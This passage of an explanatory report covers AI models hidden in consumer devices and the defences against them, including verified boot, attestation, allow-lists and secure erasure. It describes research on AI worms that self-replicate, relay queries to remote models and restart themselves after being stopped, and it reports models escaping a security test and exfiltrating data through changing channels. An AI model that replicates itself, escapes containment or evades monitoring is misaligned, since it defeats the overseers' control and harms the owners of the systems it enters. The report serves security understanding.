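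The privacy benefit is real but smaller than the statement suggests. According to PPC Land, Gemini Nano reads the page and picks out warning signs, such as the page's apparent purpose, and Chrome sends those findings to Google's Safe Browsing service for a final verdict. So the model runs locally, but some information about the page still leaves the computer. In May 2026 That Privacy Guy reported that Google had removed the words "without sending your data to Google servers" from the description beside the off switch. Hanff suspects that the promise was false, was about to become false, or worried Google's lawyers. The Safe Browsing step may be a simpler explanation, because it makes the old wording too broad even if the model itself never connects to the internet.

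Hanff was also wrong, or at least out of date, about the off switch. His first post says that users could stop the downloads only through experimental settings or company administration tools, or by uninstalling Chrome. Engadget noted that he had missed the switch in the ordinary settings menu. But many people could not have used it. 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026) reports that a Windows machine had the switch but a MacBook with the same version of Chrome did not. Android Authority's writer could not find it on a Mac either, and heise online did not see it on its test systems.

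In a reply to Google's defence, That Privacy Guy argued that the switch came too late even where it existed. In the profile he examined, one feature setting controlled both the download and the appearance of the on-device AI menu, so a user would not have seen the menu in time to refuse. By August 2026 the switch was a documented Chrome setting. Kerns points out that deleting the file by hand still did not prevent later downloads.

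### The legal complaint

Hanff's view that Google broke European law is separate from his evidence about the download. He relies mainly on Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service that the user explicitly requested. He argues that the rule covers the model because it is information that Google stored without asking the user.

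The remaining question is whether the exception applies. Chrome works without the model, as Hanff points out. It also never installs the model on weaker computers and deletes it when space runs low, which would be strange if the model were strictly necessary. On the other hand, browsers constantly store new files without asking, including the certificate list that arrived with Hanff's copy of the model, and few people would want to approve each one. DigiconAsia reports that Google defended the download by citing terms of service that permit automatic component updates, but that argument seems better suited to a small security fix than to a 4 GB language model.

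Hanff's claims under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, look weaker. That law covers personal data, and a file of weights identical for every user is not obviously personal. Hanff answers that Chrome profiles each computer's hardware before the download, and that the model will process personal data once someone uses it.

No regulator appears to have acted on any of this. DigiconAsia found no formal action at the time of its report. The list of Hanff's posts published with That Privacy Guy's *GTA 6, player profiling and the law* includes many written after those on Chrome, but mentions no action against Google over the model. It does mention his complaint in Malta about the AI company Anthropic. By his account, the Maltese regulator replied that the ePrivacy Directive gave people in Malta no protection against technology companies based elsewhere. If other regulators take that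 view, a complaint about Chrome could stall before anyone considers its merits.

### Unnoticed, but not concealed

Most owners probably did not know they had the model, and some who found the file did not know what it was. Android Authority corrected rumours that it was a virus or spyware. Hanff thinks Google chose the folder's name to obscure its contents, and suggests that "GeminiNanoLLM" would have been honest. The name is unhelpful, but programmers often give internal folders names like it, and Google had publicly told developers where the file was.

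An owner can fail to notice a file that nobody has tried to hide, and Google did not try to hide weights.bin. It could have split the weights into many small files, encrypted them, or disguised them as saved videos, but it did none of these. The file showed up at its full size in an ordinary folder, Chrome had a built-in page showing the state of its models, and Hanff needed only standard tools to find out when the file arrived. People quickly worked out what weights.bin was, but that gives little reassurance about a deliberately hidden model, because a determined attacker would make it harder to find and identify.

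Size mattered a great deal too, since Hanff found Gemini Nano by checking the size of a folder and noticing an extra 4 GB. Two weeks earlier, he had reported that Anthropic's Claude Desktop application installed a file of about 350 bytes in the folders of seven browsers without asking, so that the application could connect to them. No one would find a file like that by looking for missing disk space. A thin client is bigger than 350 bytes, but it is also too small to be found that way.

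Once a large model is on a computer, other programs may not need to include their own. The security company TrendAI measured Chrome's model at 4.27 GB and warns in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* that any website with an encrypted connection can run it with no consent prompt and no sign that it is in use. A script on a web page could therefore use a language model without contacting an AI service, and so without the network traffic that might reveal a thin client. The script could still do only what Chrome allows a web page to do, which is far less than an installed program can do.

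### Why integrity checks had nothing to report

Chrome's update system checked what it was installing. It first downloaded a 7 MB control file that tells Chrome where to get the model's weights. According to Hanff's logs, this file was sent over an unencrypted connection, with a digital signature to guard against tampering. The file came from Google, so it passed the check, and it would have passed even if the owner had objected to having a language model.

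An expert would also have to repeat the check after each update. Google regularly releases new versions of the model, and Chrome downloads each one in full and switches to it without interrupting the user.

Refusing all updates would be a poor defence, because it would also block security updates. Hanff's computer received the model in the same few minutes as the list of revoked certificates, which helps a browser reject websites it should no longer trust.

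### The same download on a television

The owner of a television could not repeat what Hanff did. Most sets offer no way to list the system's files or see which folder has grown. They may keep logs, but the manufacturer wrote the logging software and decides who can read the logs. The Mac's log was valuable because Apple's operating system recorded what Google's browser did. On a television, one firm usually supplies both the system and its updates, so there is no comparable independent record unless a researcher breaks into the set.

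Ordinary appliances have the same problem. HiddenLayer's researchers found the AI files on the Wyze camera by examining its internal storage, which few buyers would know how to do.

An owner could still monitor the network, since many routers show how much data each device has received. A 4 GB download to a light bulb would be very unusual, but on a television it would look like someone streaming a film. The connection would normally be encrypted, so the router could show which server the data came from but not whether it contained a film, a new menu or a language model. A 4 GB file would be a tight fit in the storage of many televisions, so the manufacturer would probably choose a smaller model, which would be even harder to notice among ordinary streaming.

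## An AI-driven worm: when the device is only a relay

A thin client relays questions to an AI model elsewhere, so it leaves no large file like the one that revealed Gemini Nano. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built a program that works partly in this way and published the results in June 2026 in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*.

### A worm in two tiers

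A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. Older worms carried a fixed set of break-in methods. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, could not get into machines with the right patch. The Toronto worm uses a language model to examine each new target and work out a way in, so patching one flaw closes only one route.

The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on real servers. Each run lasted seven days without human direction. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, about 62% of the network. Two runs reached seven generations of copies, the most in any run. It took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow for a worm, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model.

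The model was an open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. Only five of the 33 machines were supposed to have such a GPU. On the others, the worm ran only its control program, which keeps notes, carries out commands and sends queries to a machine with the model. If that machine is overloaded or offline, the program can use another. Four of the weaker machines stood in for connected devices: a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. In 91 attempts on these four, the worm gained full control 50 times.

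The team had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous networks, so the main runs simplified the upper tier by hosting the model in a shared pool outside the networks. Each copy of the worm passed its questions back through the chain of earlier copies to the starting machine, which sent them on to the pool. The main results are good evidence that relaying works, since every infected machine depended on a model somewhere else.

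In a separate test, Guan and colleagues gave the worm administrator access to the GPU machines, and it installed the model there in 22 of 32 attempts. Copying only the control program worked in 30 of the 32, so the relay was also more reliable.

### Copying the whole model

A month earlier, the AI safety group Palisade Research had tested a worm-like program with no weaker tier. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, running on two Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs, succeeded in 19% of attempts. The newer Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33% on one A100, an older data-centre GPU. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The larger Qwen refused in 77 of 124 runs.

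Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, although it was copying Qwen's weights because it had no access to its own. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded 6% of the time. At that pace, the May 2026 figures are probably too low for today's models. In another test, the 27-billion-parameter model spread from a single prompt through four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

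Every machine in such a chain needs a large GPU, and the bigger Qwen model meant transferring about 119 GB each time, so no router or television could be part of it. The Toronto design can use these weaker devices, which could affect how long a worm survives.

Matsuoka (2026) shows why with a calculation in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Suppose a network has two classes of machine. Before someone cleans it, an infected machine of the first class infects an average of 0.75 others of its own class and 0.40 of the second. A machine of the second class infects an average of 0.55 of the first and 0.45 others of its own. Within either class alone, each infection leads to an average of less than one new infection, so the worm would die out. But because the classes also infect each other, the combined infection grows by about 9% per generation.

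In general, if *a* and *d* are the rates within each class (both below 1) and *b* and *c* are the rates between them, the infection grows when

*b* × *c* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)

In the example, 0.22 is greater than 0.1375. Matsuoka made up these numbers as an illustration, and his two classes were kinds of AI agent, but the same arithmetic would apply to computers and appliances. If an owner cleaned every computer in the house, the television might reinfect them, provided it could still reach a model.

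### What the experiments leave open

Both teams made their targets easy. The Toronto researchers planted at least one flaw in every machine on their network, ran no antivirus software, and let every machine reach every other. Palisade's servers each had one simple flaw and stored a login that the agent could find, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. Real networks contain plenty of weak machines, but a worm would have to find them among better-protected ones.

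The Toronto "devices" were also virtual machines running ordinary Linux. Routers and televisions often run some form of Linux too, so the control program might work on them with modest changes. A light bulb's microcontroller usually doesn't run Linux, and someone would have to write a much smaller program for it.

Firmware signatures would have helped only a little on this network. The simulated printer accepted unsafe firmware files, and a proper signature check would probably have closed that route. But the camera had a secret key written into its software, and the sensor didn't check who was sending it commands. A manufacturer can unknowingly sign software with flaws like these, and the signature would still be valid after a worm got in through them.

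The experiment also gives little evidence about hiding, because Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would help the worm avoid detection. It did not encrypt its messages or erase its traces, and it connected on unusual ports and reused the same login details across machines. Matsuoka calls the experiment "stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation", which seems right. A stealthy version might still be feasible. The Toronto team expects that an attacker could use the same model to devise ways of erasing logs and imitating normal traffic. In two runs, without being instructed to, the worm also set its program to restart after someone stopped it.

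### What a relay gains and what it has to send

A relay that keeps notes and carries out the model's answers, as the Toronto program does, would probably need a few megabytes rather than a few kilobytes. That is still far less than the gigabytes a capable model takes up.

The relay, however, has to stay in contact with the model. If it loses the connection, it can run only its own small program. A model stored on the device could keep working offline, though, as Matsuoka points out, it could not "phone home".

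The amount of traffic depends on the job. If the worm needs 300 queries for one target and each carries 30 KB of text, the total is 9 MB. An hour of high-definition video is roughly 3 GB, so 9 MB would go unnoticed in a television's normal traffic, but it would stand out on a light bulb that normally exchanges a few kilobytes at a time. Secret listening would need far less traffic, provided the device sent text rather than audio.

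### What the network can show

Besides the amount of data, a router can record which servers a device looks up. A device usually has a server's name rather than its numerical address, so it first gets the address from a name server. A log of these lookups is easy to keep and often shows which company a device is contacting. Such lookups exposed the Keenadu backdoor in Android tablets.

A relay's author can make this harder by encrypting the program's lookups, or by storing a numerical address so that it needs none. Neither method hides the connection itself, and a bulb that contacts an unknown address without a lookup would deserve attention. But the owner has to be watching, and few people read their router's logs.

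Companies with security staff are often slow to detect an intrusion too. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days, which is longer than an entire Toronto run. Their own agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make each new copy.

Some relay traffic may never reach the internet. In the Toronto design, a weak device can send its queries to an infected computer on the same network. In a home, that might be a gaming PC, since Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model is small enough to run on a high-end gaming card. A log of internet connections would not show traffic between a television and that PC, so the owner would need equipment that also records traffic between devices.

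An AI agent can also change its route when someone blocks it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In Matsuoka's account, they sent commands and stolen data through public paste sites, file-sharing services and other ordinary websites, and switched to another channel whenever one failed. A defender who blocks known bad addresses one at a time will struggle to stop such an agent. For a device with a simple job, it is better to block every connection except the few it needs.

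### Lists of permitted connections

An internet standard, RFC 8520, already describes how to do this. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) defines a system, known as MUD, in which the maker publishes a list of the connections a device needs. Its example is a light bulb that the owner controls by phone. The bulb has to reach one online service that links it to the phone app, but it has no reason to contact a news site or the refrigerator.

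When the bulb joins the network, it sends out the web address of its list. A program on the router, or on another machine that manages the network, downloads the list and checks the maker's signature. The router then allows the listed connections and blocks the rest.

This would obstruct a Toronto-style worm by preventing an infected bulb from sending questions to a computer running the model or attacking other devices in the house. This protection would work even if nobody knew the bulb was infected, as long as the router enforced the rules on traffic inside the home as well as traffic leaving it.

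MUD is much weaker against a dishonest maker, because the maker writes the list. Lear and colleagues designed MUD mainly to protect devices from outside threats. A firm that put a relay in its firmware could list the relay's server from the start or add it later, since the router is supposed to adopt the maker's changes to the list. The network's owner may overrule the list, but would have to know which entry to distrust.

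According to the standard, MUD on its own also does not suit devices with very broad communication patterns. A television with a web browser and dozens of streaming apps, for example, would need a list so long or so general that a relay could probably find a permitted destination. MUD is therefore most useful for bulbs, plugs and locks, which can't run a capable model themselves and would need a relay to use one.

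### Control through the maker's own servers

A relay is hardest to detect when it uses the manufacturer's ordinary cloud service, and the device may not need any new code to act as one. A fault in robot vacuums from the Chinese drone maker DJI showed this in February 2026.

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. He could see and hear through their cameras and microphones and put together floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the problem to the news site The Verge and did not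 exploit it.

The fault was in DJI's message server, which passes commands and data between vacuums and phone apps. According to DroneXL (2026), the server did not limit which devices a logged-in user could reach. Azdoufal did not break into the server, according to TechSpot, and he did not alter anyone's vacuum. The other vacuums ran DJI's own firmware and carried out commands from DJI's server, as they were designed to.

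A firmware check would have found nothing wrong with any of them, because their hashes would have matched the official release and the signatures would have been valid. Even a careful code audit would have shown only a vacuum that sends video to its maker and follows the maker's instructions, which is how the product is supposed to work.

DJI had paid for checks of this kind. Its *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists a 2025 security rating for the Romo, the highest that the testing company UL Solutions awards, and describes it as including "binary code security audits". Another firm, TÜV SÜD, had certified the vacuum against a standard that covers secure updates. Both assessments may have been correct about the device, because the fault was on a server.

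Traffic monitoring would not have worked much better. The Verge, quoted in Briefly's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, reported that each vacuum sent data to DJI every three seconds. That is 28,800 messages a day, all to a server that any list of permitted connections would have to include. An owner might have noticed a long video upload while nobody was using the app, but a few extra commands would have gone unnoticed among the routine messages.

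DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* calls the fault a "backend validation issue" and says the company found it in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, and attributed most of the activity it saw to researchers' tests. Vacuum Wars' *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Exposes Data* dates the automatic fixes to 8 and 10 February. Owners did not have to do anything, so many may never have known that a stranger could have looked around their homes.

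No AI controlled the vacuums in this case. But an AI model with Azdoufal's token, or with legitimate access to DJI's servers, could have used the cameras, microphones and wheels of thousands of them without storing anything on the devices. The same is true of any appliance that can be controlled through its maker's cloud, although an intruder could do far less with a bulb than with a vacuum.

One remedy is to make the device depend less on the cloud. DJI has announced a "Local Data Mode" in which the Romo will process everything itself and upload no video or maps. With that mode on, a large upload would be a clear sign of trouble, and an owner could see it in the router's traffic figures without decrypting anything.

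## How a device checks its own firmware, and how it proves the result to others

DJI's robot vacuums would have passed a firmware check because nobody had changed their firmware. Two main kinds of check can catch altered firmware. The device can examine its firmware as it starts and refuse to run an altered version, or it can report what it loaded to another machine, which decides whether to trust the device. Android, Google's operating system for phones, tablets and many televisions, has a well-documented start-up check called Android Verified Boot.

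### From the chip to the operating system

A chain of checks has to begin with something the device trusts without checking, called its root of trust. In a typical Android device, this consists of a short program that the chip maker builds permanently into the processor and a fingerprint of the device maker's public key. The device maker burns the fingerprint into tiny fuses in the chip. Copperhead, which develops a security-focused version of Android, notes in *Verified boot* that this step is irreversible.

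When someone switches the device on, the checks run in this order:

1. The built-in program reads the bootloader, which is the program that starts the operating system, and the maker's public key. It hashes the key and compares the result with the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the bootloader's signature.
2. The bootloader reads a small signed file called vbmeta and checks its signature with a public key stored in the bootloader.
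3. The vbmeta file contains the expected hash of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The bootloader hashes the kernel and starts it if the two values match.
4. The vbmeta file also contains a single hash that stands for the whole system partition, the section of storage that holds most of Android. The kernel uses this hash to check each piece of the partition as programs read it.

Each step depends on the one before. U-Boot is a bootloader common in embedded devices, and its documentation, *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, puts the integrity of the bootloader itself out of scope, so the chip has to check it. If the chip doesn't, an attacker can install a bootloader that skips all the later checks. Simpler connected devices use a shorter chain. In the one *RTFM* (2024) describes, a built-in program checks the bootloader and the bootloader checks the firmware.

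A maker can also let another firm sign part of an Android system. The vbmeta file then contains that firm's public key and the name of the partition it controls, instead of a hash of the partition's contents. According to Android's documentation, the firm can update its partition without any change to the main vbmeta file. This is convenient for a brand that buys software from a supplier, but the brand then approves only the supplier's key, not any particular code. The supplier could add a language model after the brand's last review, and every signature would still be valid.

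These checks are strict only on a locked device. Many Android devices let their owners unlock them to install a different system, and a failed check then no longer stops the device from starting. To unlock the device, the owner has to confirm the change in person, and the device erases all user data. It then shows a warning for at least 10 seconds at every start, so a buyer should be able to see if a reseller unlocked a tablet to install altered firmware. However, Android's developers describe these rules as recommendations, so the maker of a cheap tablet could leave out the warning.

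### Updates, and the counter that blocks old versions

A signature stays valid after the maker finds a flaw in the code. An attacker could install an old official update with a known flaw on a fully patched device, then break in through that flaw. The old update would pass the signature check because the maker signed it.

Android blocks this with a rollback index, a number that the maker puts in the signed vbmeta file and raises when it fixes a security flaw. The device keeps its own copy of the highest index it has accepted and starts a new system only if

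index in the firmware ≥ index stored on the device

Suppose the current firmware has index 5 and the maker fixes a flaw in an update with index 6. Once the device has accepted the update, it stores the number 6 and rejects anything with index 5. Devices that keep two copies of the system raise the stored number only after the new copy has started successfully, so they can still go back to the old one if the update fails. The number is kept in storage designed to reveal tampering, because an attacker who could reset it to 5 could make the device accept the flawed firmware again.

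Android's documentation says verified boot checks that code has no "known security flaws", but the device only compares the two numbers. The protection therefore depends on the maker raising the index. If the maker never sets one, it stays at zero and the device accepts every signed version.

Rollback protection can also work against an owner. If a television maker adds a language model in an update and raises the rollback index, the owner can't reinstall the earlier version, even from a genuine signed copy. Unlocking the television would reset the stored index, but it would also erase the owner's data, and many makers don't allow unlocking.

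### A hash tree over four gigabytes

The bootloader can hash a kernel quickly because the kernel is small. But hashing a 4 GB system partition at 200 MB per second would add about 20 seconds to every start, and much of that time would be spent on files that nobody opens that day.

Android instead uses dm-verity, a feature of the Linux kernel. Android's *Implement dm-verity* explains how the maker prepares the partition. The maker's software divides it into blocks of 4 KB and computes a SHA-256 hash of each one. It packs the hashes into new 4 KB blocks, hashes those, and repeats the process until all the hashes fit in one block. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so each block holds 128 of them, as in the example in the Linux kernel documentation. For a 4 GB partition, the tree looks like this:

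| Layer | Contents | Blocks of 4 KB |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The system partition itself | 1,048,576 |
| Bottom layer of hashes | One hash for each data block | 8,192 |
| Middle layer | One hash for each block in the bottom layer | 64 |
| Top layer | One hash for each block in the middle layer | 1 |

The hash blocks take up about 32 MB, or 0.8% of the partition. The maker puts the hash of the top block, called the root hash, in the signed vbmeta file. This 32-byte hash is enough to detect a change anywhere in the 4 GB partition.

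Suppose somebody changes one byte in data block 700,000, counting from zero. This completely changes the block's hash. That hash belongs in block 5,468 of the bottom layer, so the correct contents of that block change, and so does its hash. This second hash belongs in block 42 of the middle layer, whose own hash belongs in the top block, so the correct contents of both blocks change, and so does the root hash.

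The device can detect the change without rebuilding the whole tree. When a program reads block 700,000, the kernel hashes the block and compares the result with the hash in the bottom layer. If the attacker changed only the data, this comparison fails. If the attacker also corrected the hashes above it, everything matches until the kernel reaches the root hash in vbmeta, which the attacker can't replace without the maker's private key.

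The kernel then reports a read error, as if the storage were damaged. Some apps can carry on without the missing data, while others crash. The maker can also set the device to restart or try a second copy of the system. Since Android 7.0, the partition can include error-correcting data, so the kernel may be able to reverse a change of a few bytes. Blocks that no program reads go unchecked, so altered data could stay in the partition for years, though it would cause an error as soon as a program tried to read it in the normal way.

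### A hidden model in four places

Suppose somebody wants to hide a 500 MB language model in an Android television. At 4 bits per weight, the model would have about 1 billion parameters, enough for a simple chat, and would fill 128,000 blocks.

If an intruder copies the model into a system partition that the maker has already signed, some blocks will no longer match their hashes. The television will probably fail early in its start-up, because adding a file also changes the partition's list of files, which the system has to read. The intruder could build a new hash tree on a laptop in well under a minute, but its root hash would be different. Putting that root hash in vbmeta would invalidate the signature, and a locked television would not start. Verified boot handles this case better than any other, provided the maker has kept its key secret and the checks contain no mistakes.

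The same model in **writable user storage** would not affect the checks, because nobody can sign a fixed hash of an area that changes whenever someone installs an app or adjusts a setting. Chrome put Gemini Nano in the equivalent place on desktop computers. The model would still need a program to run it, which could be an app in the same storage or a runtime in the signed system. Verified boot does hinder an intruder, who can't alter the system partition to regain full control at each start. A factory reset would normally delete the model, but if a loader in the signed system had downloaded it, the loader could download it again.

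A **radio chip** typically has at most a few megabytes of storage, which is too little for this model but might be enough for a thin client. Whether Android Verified Boot would detect the client depends on how the chip gets its firmware. Many Wi-Fi chips load it from the main storage at each start, where the hash tree can cover it. On standard phone platforms, Copperhead lists the cellular radio's firmware among the parts that the chain of signatures covers. But a radio with its own flash memory may be outside the chain. In that case, only the radio's maker can decide whether the radio checks its firmware, and the television could correctly verify all of Android while a thin client ran on the radio chip.

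If somebody adds the model **before the maker signs the image**, the maker's software will include it in the hash tree like any other file. The root hash will cover it, the signature will be valid, and every television of that type will start normally, as the tablets with the Keenadu backdoor did. Verified boot will then protect the model, because if an owner deletes it from the system partition, the next check will fail.

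### Measured boot

Android Verified Boot is a form of secure boot, so a locked device won't run firmware that fails the check. A device with measured boot may run the firmware anyway, but it keeps a record of what it loaded. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds that hash, known as a measurement, to a protected register. On PCs, the register is usually in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip separate from the main processor. Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only trigger this operation:

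new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. With SHA-256, the register starts as 32 zero bytes. The built-in program hashes the bootloader, appends the result to the zeros, and hashes the combined 64 bytes to get the register's new value. The bootloader then hashes the kernel and combines the result with that value in the same way. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order.

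An altered bootloader can't remove itself from this record, because the built-in program measured it before it ran. It could submit a false measurement for the kernel, but the register would already contain the wrong value. To produce the expected final value, it would need to find a false measurement that hashed to that value, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ guesses.

A device with measured boot alone starts as usual with the altered bootloader, so its owner might never notice the change. The wrong value in the register matters only if somebody reads it and knows what it should be. Perito and Tsudik compare this with secure boot in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, explaining that the TPM stores the hashes but a remote machine has to find the problem.

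Measured boot also misses an intruder who breaks in over the network after the device has started, because the register contains only measurements taken during startup. ReDAS, a system from 2009, extended the record to running programs. It checked certain properties of a program each time the program made a system call, and recorded violations in the TPM. An attacker could avoid detection by not violating those properties, and checking more properties caused more false alarms.

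### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gives another machine a trustworthy copy of the record. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) lists three roots of trust that a device needs for this: one to measure the software, one to store the measurements and one to report them. A start-up check on the device itself needs only the first.

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a general design for how a device can prove the state of its software to others. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it in 2023. The design divides the work between three parties. The attester is the device, which measures its software and signs a report. The verifier compares the report with expected values. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide, for example, whether to let the device onto a network.

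Suppose an office allows only unaltered tablets on its Wi-Fi. When a tablet tries to join, the verifier sends it a random number. The tablet's protected hardware signs the number together with the recorded hashes, using a private key that ordinary software on the tablet can't read. The random number prevents an altered tablet from passing the check with a report signed before the alteration. If the signature is valid and the hashes match the expected values, the verifier tells the Wi-Fi equipment to let the tablet in.

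The verifier has to get the expected hashes, called reference values, from an outside source. It also needs an outside endorsement, which gives it reason to believe that the tablet's key is in protected hardware. According to Birkholz and colleagues, both typically come from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer's official image contains a hidden language model, the expected hashes cover it, so a tablet with the model will pass and a tablet with the model removed will fail.

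The expected values can be public. Android can compute one hash over all its vbmeta data, and a device can include that hash in a signed report. For Google's Pixel phones, Android's tools let anyone download the factory image and calculate the same hash, and Google also keeps a public log of these images. An outsider can therefore work out the expected hash without asking Google's servers about a particular phone, although a matching hash doesn't show what the code does.

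A report may also leave out part of the device. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large router in which each module measures its own software and a main module collects the results. A television could do the same with its radio chip, but only if the chip can produce measurements. Otherwise the television's report can be accurate and still omit a thin client in the radio chip.

Manufacturers can use attestation to keep an AI model hidden from the device's owner. *RFC 9334* includes protecting a machine learning model as intellectual property among its example uses, and lists the customer as a possible attacker. The device proves to the manufacturer's server that its software is unaltered, and the server then sends either the model or a key to decrypt a copy already on the device. If a researcher modified a television to inspect it, the television might fail this test and never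 receive the key. The researcher could still see a large encrypted file, but would have trouble working out what was in it.

### Why a kettle usually has no verifier

The relying parties in *RFC 9334* are organisations such as banks, healthcare providers and power grid operators. They have a reason to reject altered devices and the staff to run the checks. The owner of a connected kettle doesn't have the software to request a report or a list of the hashes each firmware version should produce. The kettle may also lack the protected key it would need to sign a report.

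Even for organisations, reading the reports is specialised work. A 2026 draft standard in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it "unrealistic" to expect every relying party to assess the evidence itself, and assigns the job to a verifier. For a kettle, the obvious verifier is the maker's cloud service. If a reseller had altered a few kettles, the maker could spot them and warn the owners. But this wouldn't help an owner who distrusts the maker, because the maker would supply the firmware, the expected hashes and the verdict.

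A home router could act as the verifier instead, just as it can enforce a list of permitted connections. Kettle makers would have to publish their firmware hashes in a common format and use chips that can sign reports. An independent testing group could then publish a list of the firmware versions it had examined, and the router could reject devices running anything else. The technical components exist, but few people would pay more for a kettle that supported this.

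### Proofs of secure erasure

For a very cheap device without protected hardware, a verifier could request a hash of the device's memory, but malware on the device may produce the response. Perito and Tsudik describe one way to cheat, in which the malware compresses the legitimate code, hides in the space this frees, and decompresses the code whenever the verifier checks it. Some earlier methods also timed the response, because cheating should slow the device down, but researchers found ways around several of them.

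In 2010, Perito and Tsudik proposed erasing hidden code without looking for it. A verifier, such as a laptop, sends the device enough random data to fill all its writable memory, and the device has to send the same data back. If the returned data matches, the memory had no room left for anything else. The verifier then installs clean firmware.

Suppose a device has 1,000 bytes of writable memory, and a hidden program takes up 100 of them. The verifier sends the device 1,000 random bytes, which can't be reliably compressed. If the hidden program stays in memory, the device can keep only 900 of the random bytes and has to guess the other 100. Its chance of guessing all 800 bits correctly is 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰. The device must therefore either overwrite the hidden program or fail the test.

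Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version with a short answer. The device replies with a message authentication code, which is like a hash that also depends on a key. The key is the last part of the random data, at least 128 bits long, so the device must store everything else before it can start the calculation. With an ordinary hash, the device could do the calculation as the data arrived and throw each piece away.

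They tested this on a MicaZ, a small wireless sensor with 644 KB of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and calculating the answer took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the method. To save time, the verifier could ask about only a sample of the blocks. If hidden code occupies a share *s* of the memory and the verifier checks *t* random blocks, the chance of detecting it is

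1 − (1 − *s*)ᵗ

With 1% of the memory occupied and 512 blocks checked, that is about 99.4%. The paper prints 99.94%, apparently by mistake.

At the sensor's speed of 11,000 bytes per second, filling 4 GB would take four and a half days. A television with a 10 MB per second connection could receive the same amount in about seven minutes, so speed alone doesn't rule out the method for larger devices, though the owner would lose all the apps and settings.

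The method's assumptions are a bigger problem. The verifier must know exactly how much memory the device has, and the hardware must be unmodified. The program that receives the data and calculates the answer must be in a small area of memory that malware can't rewrite. These assumptions are reasonable if an outsider infected the device over the network, but a dishonest maker could break them by adding a memory chip that isn't in the specifications. More simply, the maker could include the model in the supposedly clean firmware, and the verifier would reinstall the model right after erasing it.

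The method also assumes that the device gets no outside help during the test, which makes it particularly weak against a thin client. The hidden program could stay in memory, forward the random data to a computer elsewhere, and pass on that computer's answer. Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming the device's radio to prevent this.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, found a method that removes the need for jamming. After the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks one at a time and times each reply. A distant computer helping the device may have the right answer, but it can't send the answer to the verifier in time. This requires the verifier to be closer to the device than any such helper is, and the helper's connection to be relatively slow. In two of their three protocols, the verifier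 sends only a short starting value, from which the device computes the data that fills its memory. The researchers designed this computation so that a device that keeps only part of the result needs noticeably longer to recreate the rest.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compares seven protocols on three microcontrollers connected to a laptop by Bluetooth. On the fastest chip, Perito and Tsudik's protocol took 23.2 seconds to erase 8 KB. A 2011 protocol, which has the device compute the data that overwrites its memory, took 1.9 seconds. Both work only if the device has no outside help. The fastest protocol from Bursuc and colleagues took 7.2 seconds and works even if the device has help, but it guarantees the erasure of only 90% of the memory. An attacker who keeps more than the other 10% has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.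 A tenth of 8 KB is about 800 bytes, which is probably too little for a working thin client, but a tenth of a 16 MB chip would be 1.6 MB, which is plenty.

These tests measured speed, and each erased a fixed area of 2 to 8 KB instead of the whole memory. Gil-Pons and colleagues say that a real deployment would need a version adapted to each device. An appliance's maker would also have to build the erasing program into the chip, so the method suits future products more than appliances already in use.

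### How many devices use secure boot

No one seems to have published a figure for the share of consumer devices that have secure boot switched on. The share is hard to measure from a distance because researchers can download a product's firmware and see whether it is signed, but the setting that makes the chip check the signature is often a fuse inside the device. Two products could therefore run the same signed file even if only one would reject an altered copy.

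The closest evidence comes from large collections of firmware. *SoK* (2024) examined 1,797 real firmware samples for Arm's Cortex-M processors, a very common type of microcontroller, and found that most of them seldom used the chips' hardware security features. Those features include more than secure boot, so the result doesn't give a percentage for secure boot alone. It does show that a product may not use the security features its chip offers. In *Unveiling IoT Security in Reality*, Nino, Lu and colleagues (2024) gathered a larger set of 8,432 microcontroller images, 3,692 of them unique, from at least 11 chip vendors. Even a collection that large can't show how the makers set the fuses.

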